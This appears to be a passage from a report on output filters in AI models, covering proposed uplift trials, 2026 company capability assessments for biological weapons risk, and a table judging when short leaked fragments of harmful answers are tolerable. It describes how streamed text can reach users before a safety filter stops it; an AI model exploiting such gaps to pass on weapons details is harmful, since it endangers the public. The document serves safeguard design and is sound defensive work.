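No published trial appears to have given people answers that a filter had cut off. The nearest work, *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), studies how safeguards change the help available from biology assistants, but its "uplift" is a change in benchmark scores, and the paper cautions that claims about human capability need other evidence. Its automatic grader also failed a qualification test, so the study couldn't establish how much harmful content the safeguards had removed. The attack tests by Cunningham and colleagues counted only attacks that answered most of the target questions, so they don't show whether partial answers help either.

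A direct test would need three groups working on the same harmless stand-in task. All three would have internet access, but the second would also get interrupted answers and the third would get complete ones. The difference in performance between the first two groups would be the uplift from leaks. Researchers could vary where the filter stops the answer, and recruit both novices and people with relevant training.

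Such a trial would have to be very large if run in a laboratory. If 6.6% of people succeed without help, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, each group would need roughly 2,000 people for the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 9%. A cheaper version could use written troubleshooting problems, each with one detail missing. It would probably overstate what a novice could do with a fragment, because it wouldn't test hands-on skill, but it could show how much more a trained reader gets than a novice from the same 30 tokens.

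### What companies reported in 2026

Without such trials, the companies' own assessments are the main guide to what newer models can do. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of weapons. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

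Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold. With real-time classifiers and other protections, the company considers the remaining catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible". In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. OpenAI uses a different scale and rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its biology research model, High but below Critical.

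These judgements don't contradict the laboratory trial. They concern newer models and people who may have a degree, whereas most of the trial's participants were undergraduates and half of them studied something other than biology. They are also precautionary, since a company can treat a model as dangerous without having measured how many more people would succeed with its help. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

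The concern about skilled readers has grown. Anthropic's June report on Mythos 5 places the model below CB-2 but calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The trade publication HLTH (2026) reported that the company responded by sending many biology and chemistry requests for Fable 5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. A user whose request goes to the older model gets no fragment of the stronger model's answer, however slow the output filter is.

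The reader who gains the most from a short leak is probably someone with enough training to recognise the missing detail but nobody to ask about it. A well-resourced team probably gains less, because it can hire people or run its own experiments to find one missing number. Replacing a world-class specialist would take long and repeated help, which a short leak doesn't provide.

### Choosing a safeguard by harm and reader

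The table applies these arguments to a leak of a few dozen tokens. Its judgements are inferences from the form of each harm and from trials with complete answers.

| Harm | Reader | Is the leak tolerable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long laboratory procedure | Novice | Usually, if the filter also stops the answers to follow-up questions | The reader still lacks most of the steps, the means to check them and the hands-on skill |
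| Long laboratory procedure | Trained person with one gap | No, if the missing detail is short | The fragment may be all that the reader needed |
| Development of a new weapon | Well-resourced team | Often, though a key idea could be an exception | The work takes extended help, and the team has other ways to fill small gaps |
| Multi-stage cyber attack | Person with software tools | Only if the leak leaves substantial work | Checking is quick, and tools may do the remaining steps |
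| Access key or short working command | Anyone | No | The text works as soon as someone copies it |
| Private personal data | Anyone | No | Disclosure is itself the harm |
| Method of self-harm | Person at risk | No | The reader may need no further help |

When a short part of an answer is harmful by itself, stopping the stream quickly isn't enough, because the user may see that part before even the fastest filter reacts. Only a hold-back buffer long enough to cover the filter's slow detections prevents this. For a password or an address, the system can hold back one sentence and remove the sensitive string before showing the rest.

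The first two rows are difficult for an operator because the text is the same and only the reader differs. A question about laboratory technique doesn't reveal whether the person asking is a novice or a chemist, and users can lie about it. An operator who tolerates the leak because novices can't use it also lets it reach chemists. For the most severe subjects, choosing the buffer for the most capable reader likely to ask is therefore safer, even though novices will wait an extra second or two for their answers.
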